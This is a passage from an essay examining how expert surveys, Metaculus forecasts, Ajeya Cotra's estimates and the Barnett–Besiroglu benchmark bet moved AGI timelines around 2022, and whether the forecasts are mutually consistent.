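AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) ran from June to August and repeated a 2016 survey almost word for word. Alexander reports that 17% of the researchers contacted replied, compared with 21% in 2016. The main question was when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to the 2050s in the 2022 survey.

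This change is much smaller than the weak question's fall of more than a decade in three months, and the definition is far more demanding. A researcher could have moved their date for the weak tests a great deal without changing this one. Wording alone also shifted the 2016 survey's median by 77 years, to 2138, when the question asked about machines doing every occupation instead of every task.

The survey's 32 narrower milestones are closer to the Metaculus criteria, and their expected dates moved in odd directions. The date for matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, moved from 2051 to 2027. The date for giving good answers to questions without a definite correct answer moved from 2026 to 2032. Yet Alexander's judges decided that ChatGPT met that milestone about three months after the survey ended.

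The researchers also expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2025, although the judges dated that achievement to 2021. Many respondents apparently didn't know what language models could already do, or hadn't thought about these questions before. The small change in their dates is therefore weak evidence that the papers deserved little response.

The strong question requires the AI to assemble a model car. In 2022 the researchers gave an even chance that a robot could assemble any Lego set by 2027. If Metaculus forecasters were similarly optimistic about the model car, they could easily have given it a 64% chance by 2057, and news about language models could have moved the strong question's forecast nearly as much as the weak one's.

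Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI for the foundation Open Philanthropy, moved her median by about as much as Metaculus did, but over two years. Her 2020 model, which estimated when AI developers could afford enough computing power to match a human brain, gave a median of 2052 for transformative AI. In 2022 she changed her date to 2040. By Alexander's count, only one and a half of her four reasons concerned the impressive performance of GPT models. The others were a lower bar for "transformative" and corrections to her estimates, including the one for the cost of computing, so a large part of the change had little to do with new results.

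#### Barnett's bet

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the strong question, and Tamay Besiroglu offered their bet within days of the PaLM paper. They bet that no more than one of seven milestones would be met by a deadline. The milestones included a score above 80% on every MMLU subject, a score above 90% on MATH, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a robot that could wash and put away dishes.

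Two people accepted the bets. Tomás B. took the one with a January 2026 deadline at even odds, staking $500 to win $500. Nathan Helm-Burger took the one with a January 2030 deadline, staking $1,500 to win $500.

The low number of takers, which later surprised Barnett, doesn't show that the alarm that April was insincere. The later bet made sense only for someone who gave two or more milestones at least a 75% chance by 2030, while the alarm post had given a probability of just over 30% for extremely dangerous systems within seven years. Several readers also pointed out that money is worth little to someone who expects a catastrophe before the bet pays out.

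The milestones don't translate into a Metaculus date because the other side needed only two of the seven to win, while the Metaculus questions require every criterion to be met. Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet but accepted it because, at those odds, he needed only a 25% chance of winning. He also thought there was a huge gap between high benchmark scores and AI transforming the economy.

Barnett later separated progress on a test from progress toward AGI unusually well. After Minerva's MATH result at the end of June, he put his chance of winning the 2026 bet at 50%. He had downloaded MATH, found that many problems needed only routine substitution, and concluded that the test was easier than he had believed. He moved his median AGI date earlier by only a few years. The news changed his opinion of the benchmark more than his opinion of AI, which is what one would expect if Carey's objection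 is right.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both well before the first deadline. Barnett had distinguished the tests from general intelligence most carefully, but he ended up moving his dates for both. Around the time he conceded, he said that over two years his median for AI scoring very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI radically transforming human life from about 2070 to 2047.

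### From weak AGI to superintelligence

casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months*, opened a question on the wait between weak AGI and superintelligence, which can check the other two for consistency. If superintelligence can come no earlier than strong AGI, that wait should apparently be at least as long as the gap between the weak and strong medians, as one commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* argued.

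| Date | Gap between weak and strong medians | Median wait from weak AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 87 months | 41 months |
| Around the start of 2023 | 11 years | about 10 months |
| October 2025 | 68 months | 32.6 months |
| Latest listing, 2026 | 38 months | 28 months |

The 41-month figure comes from an issue of Alexander's newsletter that *Superintelligence*, an index to his posts, quotes. It apparently refers to casens's question.

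The forecasts fail the commenter's test every time, but the test is too strict because medians can't be subtracted this way.

| Probability | Weak AGI | Superintelligence | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2026 | 2027 | 1 year |
| 25% | 2027 | 2040 | 13 years |
| 45% | 2045 | 2046 | 1 year |

A forecaster can, without contradiction, put the median for weak AGI at 2027 and the median for superintelligence at 2040 while giving a 75% chance that the wait between the two will be one year.

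The April 2022 quartiles impose a weaker condition. Forecasters gave weak AGI about a 75% chance of arriving by 2045 and strong AGI a 50% chance. If both forecasts were right, there was at least a 25% chance that weak AGI would arrive by 2045 and that strong AGI, and therefore superintelligence, would arrive only after that year. The median wait could still be short.

The forecasts' movement is harder to defend. The expected wait for superintelligence fell by about three quarters between summer 2022 and the start of 2023, when the strong median was still eleven years later than the weak one. The most likely reason is that different people were answering, since casens's question has attracted far fewer forecasters than the weak one. Some of the difference between the falls in the weak and strong forecasts may also come from different people answering each question.

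Forecasters did get a simpler comparison right by predicting a shorter wait for a superintelligent "oracle", a system that only has to answer questions, than for superintelligent AI in general. The median for the oracle in Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) was 22.4 months in October 2025.

### The records that would settle the newcomer question

Measuring how much newcomers mattered would require every forecast on the weak question from early March to the end of June 2022, each with a timestamp and account number, plus the older forecasts that still counted in March. The median could then be recalculated without anyone who joined after mid-March. If it stayed near 2042, newcomers had started the fall, and if it still fell to about 2032, existing forecasters could have produced the fall alone. The order of the forecasts would show whether existing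 forecasters had moved first or followed the newcomers.

Matching accounts across the weak and strong questions would be just as valuable. Comparing each person's forecasts on both questions before and after PaLM would show whether people who moved the weak date also moved the strong one, without the results being skewed by different people forecasting on each question.

Metaculus's question pages show the combined forecast and the number of participants, but not each person's forecast history. The data behind Hassoun and colleagues' weighting rule also lacked these histories. Histories listed by anonymous account number would be enough.

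Even complete records would leave some causes unclear. Daniel Kokotajlo, who already expected AGI early, wrote in a comment Alexander quotes that he returned to the question in April and May after two years without forecasting on it. He had recently started a job at OpenAI, but said his date moved earlier mainly because he thought the question through again. He added that dramatic news often prompts people to rethink a question even when the news isn't what changes their minds. His account history would show an existing forecaster moving to an earlier date just after the papers came out, which could easily be mistaken for a response to their results.
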